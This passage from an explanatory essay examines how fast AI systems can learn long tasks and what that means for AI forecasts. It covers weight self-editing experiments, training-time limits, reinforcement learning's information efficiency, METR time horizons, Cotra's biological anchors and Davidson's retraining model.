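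The best edit added 0.5 to a setting in all the layers of one type, which affects how they carry information from token to token. Fewer answers then ran out of tokens. The original model often got stuck, and once repeated a single sentence 549 times without ever answering. Fixing this is useful, but it doesn't teach the model mathematics, and there is no sign yet that a model could use direct editing to store a year of experience. Earlier in the month, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues had a frontier model edit a much smaller one, and that edit also fixed repetition.

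The paper's other experiment was closer to repair than to learning. Fan and colleagues took a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with random numbers, which reduced the copy's accuracy on 200 problems from 58.5% to 0%. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and limited the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%. Changing only the faulty matrix would have raised it to 55.0%.

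Smaller models in the same family could not edit themselves successfully. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, the 4-billion version withdrew edits that had broken it, and the 9-billion version submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues infer that the ability grows with size. That inference is plausible but rests on one model family and a handful of sessions. In late November, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication.

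### Large models and small ones

All of these methods for changing the weights come from experiments on models far smaller than those at the frontier, and few of the experiments tested one update after another:

| Method | Largest model | Result of successive updates |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 7 billion parameters | Earlier knowledge gradually declined |
| Sleep | 8 billion | Little loss after two languages |
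| Synapse | 8 billion | Not tested, all facts added at once |
| Direct editing | 27 billion | Not tested, each session began with the original weights |

It isn't clear how the results would change with model size. A bigger model has more room for new material, and Fan and colleagues' results suggest that it may be better at working on itself. But *Transformer* mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

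More modest methods already work at full scale. Developers can give a model stored notes or web search, train LoRA adapters (which Google lets customers do for its Gemini models), or occasionally update the model on a mix of old and new data. These methods avoid a full retraining, but people decide what the model should learn and when.

Among large-scale products, social media feeds come closest to learning continuously from their users, adjusting in real time to what people look at. They do a much narrower job than a chatbot, and Lambert regards them as a warning. Given companies' current incentives, he would rather they didn't offer the public chatbots that learn about people this way.

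Nothing in the table meets Liu's standard for human-level learning. A system would have to gather its own training data from whatever it encountered, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb new information without losing the old. In the experiments so far, researchers chose the passages, languages and maths problems, whereas Patel's editors had to find out for themselves what they needed to learn.

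## Must AI learn long tasks at the speed at which people learn them?

Patel's editors learned his taste by making something, hearing what he thought of it and doing better the next time. People learn most skilled work this way, and it takes them years. If AI systems have to learn the same way, faster chips may not help much, because they don't shorten the wait for a customer to reply or a cake to bake.

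In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders don't expect AI to need much less practice than people do to learn complex work. A person learns to see, walk, talk and read, then goes through school, university and a first job, and each stage builds on the one before. The sequence takes 20 to 30 years for complex work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that evolution has strongly favored faster human development, yet people still take many times longer to grow up than almost any other animal.

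They don't think every AI system would have to learn from scratch. Once one system had a chemistry degree, its developer could copy it and have the copies study different branches of chemistry at the same time. But the developer would still have to wait for the first system to finish its degree, which is why they don't expect AI chemists and lawyers until 2073.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow three ways to avoid the wait:

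- **Simulation.** A simulated oven could bake a soufflé in a fraction of a second. Someone would have to build the simulation, though, and others for all the other jobs.
- **Recorded data.** Cameras, or even sensors on people's bodies, could record work on a huge scale, and a model could learn from the recordings as language models learn from text. They don't know whether this would work or whether people would agree to it.
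- **Many agents sharing one model.** A hundred AI chefs could bake a hundred soufflés at once and pool the results. This is fine for comparing a hundred ratios of egg to flour. It is much less useful when the next experiment depends on how the last one turned out, because all hundred chefs start with the same bad technique.

They gave a 40% chance that one of these methods, or another, would let AI learn faster than people in time for 2043. They put the chance this low partly because game-playing systems had done better by practising than by studying even the best records of human games. The 40% is one of ten probabilities they multiplied to get their forecast of 0.4%. Raising it to 100% would raise the forecast only to 1%, so slow learning isn't the main reason for their pessimism.

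### A lower limit on training time

The soufflé example leads to an exact limit. Suppose training proceeds in rounds. In each round, all the agents use the current parameters and make attempts that last H hours, and the developer then updates the parameters from the results. If the skill takes K rounds to learn, then

training time ≥ K × H

Extra agents add attempts to each round, but no round can start until the previous one has finished. A thousand rounds of eight-hour attempts therefore take at least 333 days, however many agents take part. If the attempts run ten times faster, the minimum falls to 33 days.

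| Rounds | One-hour attempts | Eight-hour attempts | 30-day attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 3 days | 300 days |
| 1,000 | 42 days | 333 days | 82 years |
| 10,000 | 1.1 years | 9 years | 820 years |

How strict the limit is depends on K and H. Using more agents can reduce K, though not by much beyond the critical batch size. Starting from a capable model also reduces K. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can take a pre-trained language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and that strong gains often appear after as few as ten.

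H is the time the AI system takes, which can be much shorter than a person would take. A model that writes code ten times as fast as a programmer finishes its attempts sooner, but a model that runs a clinical trial has to wait for the patients as long as a person would. If useful feedback arrives partway through an attempt, H is only the time until that feedback.

A developer could also overlap the rounds by starting new eight-hour attempts and updating the model every hour, but each update would then rely on attempts that began with parameters eight updates old. According to the blog post, reinforcement learning on language models is extremely sensitive to this staleness and can become unstable or stop improving. Older systems that learned Atari games were much more tolerant and could learn from recordings of their earlier play. Overlapping also can't help a model correct a mistake before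 the consequences are known, so the limit still applies if a skill takes a thousand corrections, each of which depends on the result of the last.

### The argument on the forum

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that it was odd for the paper to treat learning time as an obstacle in a twenty-year forecast, since people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years. Adults learn to operate unfamiliar machines within tens of hours.

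He also thought the paper underrated parallel learning. He expected that running 10,000 copies would cut the elapsed time at least tenfold. He thought existing methods needed about 10,000 attempts in sequence, which would take about a year for a one-hour task, and he found it hard to think of physical tasks that give no useful feedback within an hour. He didn't think research and development required parallel learning, because if people can do research after 20 years of experience, a system that learns ten times as fast could do it after two.

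Sanders accepted most of this. He replied that learning time would not be an obstacle if AGI already existed, but would matter more the later AGI arrived. If researchers developed it in 2038, they would have only about four years to train it for nearly every human job. He still thought the real world would limit parallel learning. For example, he said, ten thousand copies of a model can't learn to be swimming instructors by trial and error on children. But he was open to raising the 40%, while Allyn-Feuer was more pessimistic.

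Christiano answered that if AI could learn as well as people, the training would probably take less than two years unless parallel learning was surprisingly inefficient. He knew of no evidence for such large delays. His tenfold speedup is also a judgement rather than a measurement, but by the end of the exchange they were mostly arguing about a delay of a few years. The original argument's figure of 30 years depends on AI systems learning one experience at a time, at human speed, and developers have no reason to train them that way.

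### One bit per attempt

Long tasks could also be hard to learn because each attempt uses a lot of computation and gives little information. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

Ord measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token in pre-training. As the model improves, it can predict more of the text, and Ord estimates that it then learns about 3 bits from each token.

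In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, the whole attempt gives at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

I = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information when the chance of success is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. A model learns very little per attempt from tasks it almost always fails, because failure is the expected result.

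| Training | Tokens per score | Information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Late pre-training | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on hard maths problems | 10,000 | at most 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long software tasks | 1,000,000 | at most 0.000001 bits |

The million tokens in the last row is Ord's guess, because AI companies rarely publish the length of their training attempts. The pattern would hold with other figures, and it gets worse as tasks get longer. Ord cites Steve Newman's remark that a model practising on projects that each last a month would get only one bit of information a month to learn from.

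Newman's remark assumes one attempt at a time. A thousand agents working in parallel could return up to a thousand bits a month, so the shortage of information mostly increases the compute needed for training, while the K × H limit sets the minimum training time. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, a million attempts of a million tokens each would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 9% of its pre-training compute, though the share of chip time would be higher, because chips run inefficiently when a model writes one token at a time and attention adds a lot of work on very long texts. The attempts would yield at most a million bits, whereas the pre-training data contained about 45 trillion, at 3 bits per token.

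A million bits may be enough, since the model in Thinking Machines' experiment with mathematics problems improved using scores that contained at most 320,000 bits. Ord warns that his figures are only upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, whereas much of pre-training goes into predicting details of little value, such as the exact wording of a comment on a discussion board. Developers can also give credit for partial success, though Ord doubts that this adds more than a few useful bits.

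The blog post on reinforcement learning extends the point about value. Pre-training provides far more information than a pass-or-fail score, but most of it is about predicting text, which nobody wants for its own sake, while all the information in the score is about the task. As evidence, the post says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides far more bits. The author calls the explanation speculative and cites no experiments for this comparison. But the explanation fits the fast gains that developers have been getting from reinforcement learning, which a simple count of bits would not predict.

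The two agree that scoring a model's attempts is not enough to teach it skills far from anything it can already do. Nobody could teach a model English, for example, by letting it babble and marking each attempt right or wrong. Developers therefore first train the model on examples that resemble the task, a stage known as mid-training, until it succeeds often enough for the scores to be informative. For an unfamiliar long task, producing those examples could take a long time.

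Ord's main worry is that models will become less general. DeepMind had hoped that its Atari system would use what it learned in one game to play others, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn the next. Ord expects a similar pattern as companies spend more on reinforcement learning, with large gains in the skills they train for and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he also estimates from OpenAI's published results that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning to get the improvement that comes from using 100 times as much when answering. OpenAI could manage such increases at first because it started from a very low level, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon.

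### How much data people and models need

Suppose a child hears or reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day. By age 18, the child will have taken in about 210 million words, or 280 million tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, nearly 120,000 times as many.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because it leaves out everything the child sees and touches and whatever evolution built into the brain, and because the model learns about far more subjects than any person does. A comment on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* adds that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on what they do with it, while a model in pre-training mostly reads what people happened to write.

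But a gap remains after the basic education. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Kevin Fischer, who worked on one of the first machine-learning products approved for radiology. He says a radiologist can recognise a rare condition after seeing it once, and that nobody knows how to build a model that does the same. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) also concludes that current AI needs much more data than a person to learn a new skill, and that what it learns transfers less well to new situations. According to the paper, it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved over the years.

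Forethought points out that models already learn far more efficiently from their input than from training. GPT-6 Astra, for example, needed fewer actions than the median person on most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games. A pre-trained model also starts a new game in a similar position to an adult, who can pick up an Atari game in minutes because they have already learned to see and act. The early Atari systems, by contrast, started with random parameters and had to learn everything from the score.

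Needing a lot of data makes training slow only if people have to produce the data during training. The text for pre-training already exists, and in games the computer can generate the experience itself.

### From board games to robots

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that it played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,360 games a second. One person playing hour-long games without a break would need 5,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero could learn this fast because software can play a move and identify the winner almost instantly.

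Driving has neither advantage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that by 2023 Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, had been working for 14 years without reaching human performance. It had to put cars on real roads and pay people to supervise them. Developers also rely heavily on simulation, but a simulation is only as accurate as its model of the world, and an accurate model is a large part of what the car has to learn.

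Christiano thought driverless cars were probably held back by a lack of algorithms that learn as people do, since a teenager can learn to drive with far less practice than a fleet of cars gets. He did not think their slow progress was evidence that AI has to learn in real time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already used that slow progress as evidence that the algorithms for AGI were missing, so using it again as evidence that good algorithms would still learn slowly counts the same failure twice. I would add that their explanation and his are compatible, because slow experience is a much bigger problem for inefficient algorithms.

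The K × H limit is less of a problem for robots when the skill is short. If each attempt to pick up a cup takes a robot arm ten seconds, a thousand rounds take under three hours. But if each round needs a thousand attempts, the developer needs a thousand robots, or 116 days with one, and someone has to put the cups back and repair whatever breaks. Simulation avoids these problems, and DeepMind used it in 2023 to teach small two-legged robots to play football. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe the result as the best for that type of robot but still modest, since the robots often tripped on flat ground.

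Real time matters most when the physical process is slow. A system learning to grow a crop with a four-month season would get three rounds a year. Planting more fields would let it learn more from each round, but the next round would not come any sooner. Faster chips would not help, though better simulations or better use of existing farm records could.

### Time horizons

Software is the best field in which to check whether AI must learn long tasks at human speed, because METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has measured progress there for years. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons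 of Frontier AI Models* reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Training the later model with a thousand rounds of 16-hour attempts at human speed would have taken 667 days, but only about 450 days separate the earlier model's release from the later measurement. Anthropic must therefore have used fewer rounds, faster attempts or shorter tasks whose lessons carried over to longer ones. The measurements don't show which, but they do show that models can become competent at day-long programming tasks much faster than people, who usually need years of study and practice.

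METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it currently has too few tasks to test them with. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A model that succeeds only half the time is less dependable than an employee needs to be. And a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model worked for 16 hours, or that it can learn from feedback that takes 16 hours to arrive.

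The bigger limitation is that software suits AI training unusually well. Programs run quickly, tests can check many of them automatically, and the internet is full of examples. The horizons are strong evidence against the claim that AI must always learn long tasks at human speed, but we can infer little from them about jobs without these advantages.

### Recording every job

Few people have recorded how they do their jobs, so some people object that collecting millions of examples of each job would take years or decades.

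Forethought agrees that this would be a serious problem for today's algorithms, but argues that AI systems may first automate AI research and discover a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Collecting the examples would then be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience per job.

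Forethought thinks a learning algorithm discovered inside a data centre would also work for nursing or plumbing, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. The AlphaZero algorithm can learn both chess and Go, for example, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was developed for text and also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters, and people can now use it to learn string theory.

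The calculation is good evidence that collecting enough experience need not take decades. It is weaker evidence about experience that unfolds slowly, because a thousand four-month recordings contain no complete example of a two-year project. The recordings also show only what people did, not what would have happened if the AI had tried something else. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would presumably add that learning from practice worked better than learning from recorded games in chess and Go. A very efficient learner might need little practice of its own, but nobody has built one yet, and Forethought's timetable depends on such a learner.

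Some knowledge also belongs to a single workplace. Forethought accepts that an AI system would have to learn this more slowly, by shadowing the one person who does the job. Companies may refuse to share their records because these could help competitors. Forethought expects many to agree if only they can use the resulting model, and expects firms in competitive industries to follow once a rival has shared its records. It guesses that AI would learn most work in those industries within a year of the burst of automated research, if that burst happens.

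## What does training time imply for forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters have used the amount of computation needed for training to estimate when AI systems could do tasks as difficult as AI research. They have also asked whether developers can keep paying for bigger training runs until then, and to what extent retraining would slow progress afterward.

### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on training cost is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She estimated when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she split the problem into how much computation the model would need with 2020 algorithms and when somebody could pay for it.

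Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra estimated how much computation had gone into producing the human brain. She made several estimates, which she called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain does between birth and age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation all nervous systems have done since the first neurons, assuming that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

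The other anchors take only the brain's speed from biology and ask how much training a neural network of that speed would need:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × number of data points × effective horizon length

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. The number of data points is calculated from the number of parameters, using a scaling law. For most of these anchors, Cotra assumed as many parameters as networks of that speed usually have, but for the genome anchor she assumed one parameter per byte of the human genome.

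The effective horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. For a model that predicts text, the next token provides this feedback, so the horizon is about one subjective second. If a model ran a business and learned only from the profit at the end of the year, its horizon would be 32 million seconds, and training on the same number of data points would take 32 million times as much computation. More chips can supply the extra computation, but they can't shorten the year-long wait for feedback, so the minimum training time for long tasks is a separate problem.

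Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, so she divided her weight between three ranges:

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome, horizon of years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
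| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

She gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The anchor also implied that a model trained with as much computation as AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft II, had a good chance of being transformative, and AlphaStar clearly wasn't.

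To estimate how much computation developers could afford, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, these rates multiply the computation a developer can afford by about 2.5 each year, measured by how much computation 2020 algorithms would need for the same result.

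The result was a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra chose 2050 as her median. She thought the model was too optimistic about the near future, because regulation or other obstacles could delay it, and too pessimistic about the distant future, because researchers would probably have found other ways to build it by then. When she announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were still very much in flux.

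### How the forecast has held up

A median of 2050 now looks late to most people who make such forecasts. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses an assessment by John Crox to examine what went wrong. Crox compares the forecast's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The forecast assumed effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

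Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but she didn't account for training runs getting longer. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she put at about 1.3-fold a year when it was threefold. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for about three quarters of the gap between her forecast of 3.6 and the actual 10.7.

The assumed growth rate has a large effect on the forecast date. Growing from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to the 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP of the middle horizon range takes 20 years at 3.6-fold a year, but 11 years at 10.7-fold a year. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 12 years.

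Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress on the same study of image recognition that Sevilla and colleagues later used to estimate the longest useful training run. The study implied a rate of about 1.7-fold a year, which she lowered because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her forecasting model. Alexander adds that the study measured progress on an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the big savings.

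In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI's own contribution to research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version, the date became 2030.

Alexander concludes that the basic approach was sound and that one bad input ruined the forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that estimating the computation needed for AGI was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. But it's too early to know whether that estimate was wrong, because nobody has trained a transformative model yet. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP were equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is more than the median for the lifetime anchor but about 800 times less than the median for the shortest neural network horizon.

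Alexander also claims that METR's measurements rule out the anchor based on seconds, since models already do tasks that take people hours and we still don't have AGI. This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures how long a task would take a person, whereas Cotra's effective horizon is how much experience a model needs for each piece of feedback in training. A model could learn mostly from quick feedback and still do long tasks.

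His claim that the choice of anchor matters less than it seems is better supported. A thousandfold increase in the effective horizon delays the date by 5.4 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but by only 2.9 years if it grows 10.7-fold. Errors in the anchors therefore change the forecast less when growth is fast, as long as that growth lasts.

Some early critics saw the weak points. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on very few numbers, and pointed out that little work had gone into estimating one of them, the rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noted that Cotra's use of single values for rates like this, instead of ranges, made the forecast too confident. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, partly because he expected some new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander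 thinks this hasn't happened so far, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI well before 2050.

Forecasting through effective compute has continued without the anchors. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an AI system that automates programming. It counts a system as automating programming if the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Using time horizons avoids guessing how much computation evolution did, but the forecaster still has to decide which time horizon such a system needs.

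### Cotra's later views

In 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast forward to 2040. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could help develop everything else. Much of that research is programming with quick feedback, so automating it might require a smaller model and a shorter effective horizon than she had assumed.

Cotra has since changed her mind again about the speed of progress. In January 2026 she predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she thought her forecast was much too cautious and guessed more than 100 hours.

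The same post questions whether very long tasks require their own kind of skill. Several people can't usefully work together on one small bug, because each step depends on the last. But a project that would take one programmer a month can often be split up, and one that would take years nearly always is. If AI systems can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a manager system might divide a huge project into such tasks and assign them to other systems.

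If long projects could be divided into short tasks, a model might never need to learn from feedback that takes years to arrive, which would weaken the case for the longest effective horizons. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

She now expects that in the early 2030s AI systems will outperform the best human experts at any task done remotely on a computer, according to a summary of her 2026 interview on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

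### Would retraining stop AI research from speeding up?

In his March 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson estimated how much retraining each generation would slow the feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. He called the note rough and its conclusions tentative.

He measures acceleration by how many times software must double in efficiency before the pace of research doubles. Efficiency doubles when a developer can train an equally good model with half the computation. His best guess is five doublings, but he thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

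Suppose a new model takes nine months of research and three months of training. To double the pace, research must take four and a half months and training one and a half. Five doublings of software efficiency make AI systems productive enough to do the research in half the time, but only if developers use those gains to train more capable models. These models take as much computation to train as the old one, so training still takes three months.

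Developers need a sixth doubling to shorten the training run. They use it to train an equally capable model with half the computation, which takes half as long on the same chips. The pace of progress therefore doubles after every six doublings instead of every five, and acceleration takes 20% longer.

The delay from retraining depends on how many software doublings research would otherwise have needed to double its pace. Retraining adds only 10% if the number is ten but 100% if it is one, so it slows the most explosive scenarios the most. The calculation also treats research and training as separate steps, but research can continue while a model trains, which should shorten the delay.

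The argument requires that developers can keep shortening runs by spreading the work over their chips. Davidson warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they can't. On a fixed set of chips, the computation in a run falls in proportion to its length, but the most computation that the latency limit allows falls with the square of the length. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate of that limit, a 100-day run of 10²⁹ FLOP could be shortened to no less than about ten hours. The chips would become much less efficient well before runs got that short, though larger batches would help.

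### What "infinity" means in the model

Davidson also built two simple spreadsheets, one with retraining and one without, and calculated how long software would take to "go to infinity". The phrase comes from the shape of the growth. If each group of doublings takes half as long as the previous one, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. Without retraining, a simple version of the model gives

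time to infinity = n × d / ln 2

where n is the number of software doublings that double the pace of research, and d is how long one software doubling takes at the initial pace. With n = 3 and d = 1.2 months, the formula gives 5.2 months, close to the spreadsheet's five.

Real software can't improve forever, as Davidson acknowledges. But if the limit is far away and the acceleration continues long enough, the time to infinity is still a reasonable estimate of the time to an enormous improvement. In this example, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in the first 90% of that time, and all further growth happens in the last 16 days.

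### Why five months becomes sixteen

The spreadsheet with retraining starts with an AGI that took 10²⁹ FLOP and 100 days to train. Half of the chips then search for better algorithms while the other half keep training the model. After 60 days, each new FLOP is worth four of the original ones, but most of the model's training used the old algorithms, so its total effective compute has risen only to 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. According to Davidson's table, it reaches 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 days and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 200. The 200-day figure is a 13-fold gain, although his text describes it as a hundredfold.

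In the other spreadsheet, all the chips do research and every discovery improves the AI immediately. The results, in months to infinity, are:

| Software doublings that double the pace | First software doubling, months | No retraining | Initial run of 100 days | Initial run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

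Retraining makes the process about three times as long with 100-day runs and twice as long with 30-day runs, far more than a 20% increase. Davidson attributes the difference to the starting point. The 20% figure is based on the assumption that research accelerates gradually and developers shorten their runs along the way, so training is already fast when AI takes over the research. In the spreadsheet, software progress is suddenly ten times as fast as in 2025, but training still takes as long as before.

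Developers would have reason to shorten their training runs. If software efficiency doubled every month, the formula behind the nine-month limit would give a best run length of about 42 days. That is closer to the 30-day column than the 100-day one, so ten months seems a better central estimate than sixteen for the example with n = 3. But if full automation arrived without much warning, the first run could still be long.

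So far, training runs have been getting longer. Infobae's figure of 90 to 120 days for GPT-6 Astra is close to the spreadsheet's 100 days. The trend is consistent with the theory, which predicts shorter runs only once software progress has sped up a lot, but developers have not yet shortened their runs as the 20% figure assumes they will.

### Objections to the retraining model

The spreadsheets don't isolate the effect of retraining. Giving half of the chips to training would slow research even if training were instantaneous, so part of the delay comes from sharing the chips. Developers may also give training a smaller share. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for only 10% to 23% of three companies' spending on research computing.

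In the spreadsheet, the developer also keeps adding to the old model instead of training a new one from scratch, so earlier training is never lost. A developer who had to start over each time could fall further behind than the table suggests. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil made a version with fresh runs, but he doesn't give its results.

Other simplifications make the estimated delay too long. Improvements in post-training, tools and the efficiency of running a model don't require a new base model. Davidson left these out of the spreadsheet that includes retraining, but thinks they alone could allow very fast progress.

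A deeper objection is that testing ideas about training large models takes a lot of computation, so a million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for each other's experiments. In that case, each improvement in the AI would speed up research by less, and doubling the pace could take many more than five software doublings. If it took enough of them, progress might not accelerate at all. Davidson concludes only that retraining won't prevent an acceleration that would otherwise happen.

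### What the 2026 evidence says

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about when AI might automate research, which is where Davidson's model begins. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, finds that models do far better on large software tasks when the results are easy to check. It puts the 50% time horizon on such tasks at around 20 times the figure for METR's tasks, whereas Redwood had expected about four times. The author gives a bit less than a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028.

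In March, Cotra gave a 10% chance of this by the end of 2026 and thought it much more likely within three or five years. She noted that AI systems still seemed worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity. AI agents had written a compiler to a precise specification, with some flaws, but that task requires little of either.

Redwood now predicts faster AI progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because it expects more useful AI systems to speed up AI research. This supports the existence of the feedback loop. But neither source measures how many software doublings it takes to double the pace of research, so Davidson's range is still two to more than ten.

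### Forecasts of a slowdown

Davidson's loop could run on a fixed stock of chips, because better software drives it. But AI will probably need much more computation before it can do all the research, and several forecasters expect growth in computation to slow.

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025), Epoch AI gave two reasons to expect slower growth in training compute. Investors could pay for several more orders of magnitude of compute, but they don't know what returns they will get, so they are likely to fund one step, see how the product sells and then decide on the next. Each larger step also takes longer to build. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, which would remove another source of growth.

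The supply of chips is another constraint. OpenAI's computing power grew roughly fourfold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The world's total tripled in 2025. A company can outgrow the total only by taking a larger share of it, and OpenAI and Anthropic together already had 15% to 20%.

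Supply may be growing more slowly than that comparison assumes. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate and the two companies kept quadrupling theirs, their share would go from 20% to 80% in about three years instead of five. Neither company seems to be slowing down yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

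Toby Ord expects a slowdown for another reason, which is that more computation will bring smaller gains. He had already argued that scaling up reinforcement learning would soon become impractical. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He still expected some gains from larger models and from new chips about to enter service. He also warned that time horizons might keep rising partly because developers were spending more on each answer, and that a test that ignores cost wouldn't show this extra spending.

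### Why capability might not slow much

Slower growth in computation doesn't mean that progress stops. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord on LessWrong, imagines that investment in AI stops rising as a share of the economy. Algorithms would still improve about threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute would grow 4.2-fold. The table compares this with faster growth, with algorithmic progress at threefold throughout:

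| Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute | Time for a tenfold gain | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year, the recent trend | 15-fold | 10 months | 2.6 years |
| 2.5-fold, the growth in new chips sold | 7.5-fold | 14 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.4-fold, from better hardware alone | 4.2-fold | 19 months | 4.8 years |

Even the slowest case only roughly doubles the waiting time. The last row may be too optimistic, however, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need computation. If algorithmic progress fell to twofold a year, a tenfold gain would take 27 months.

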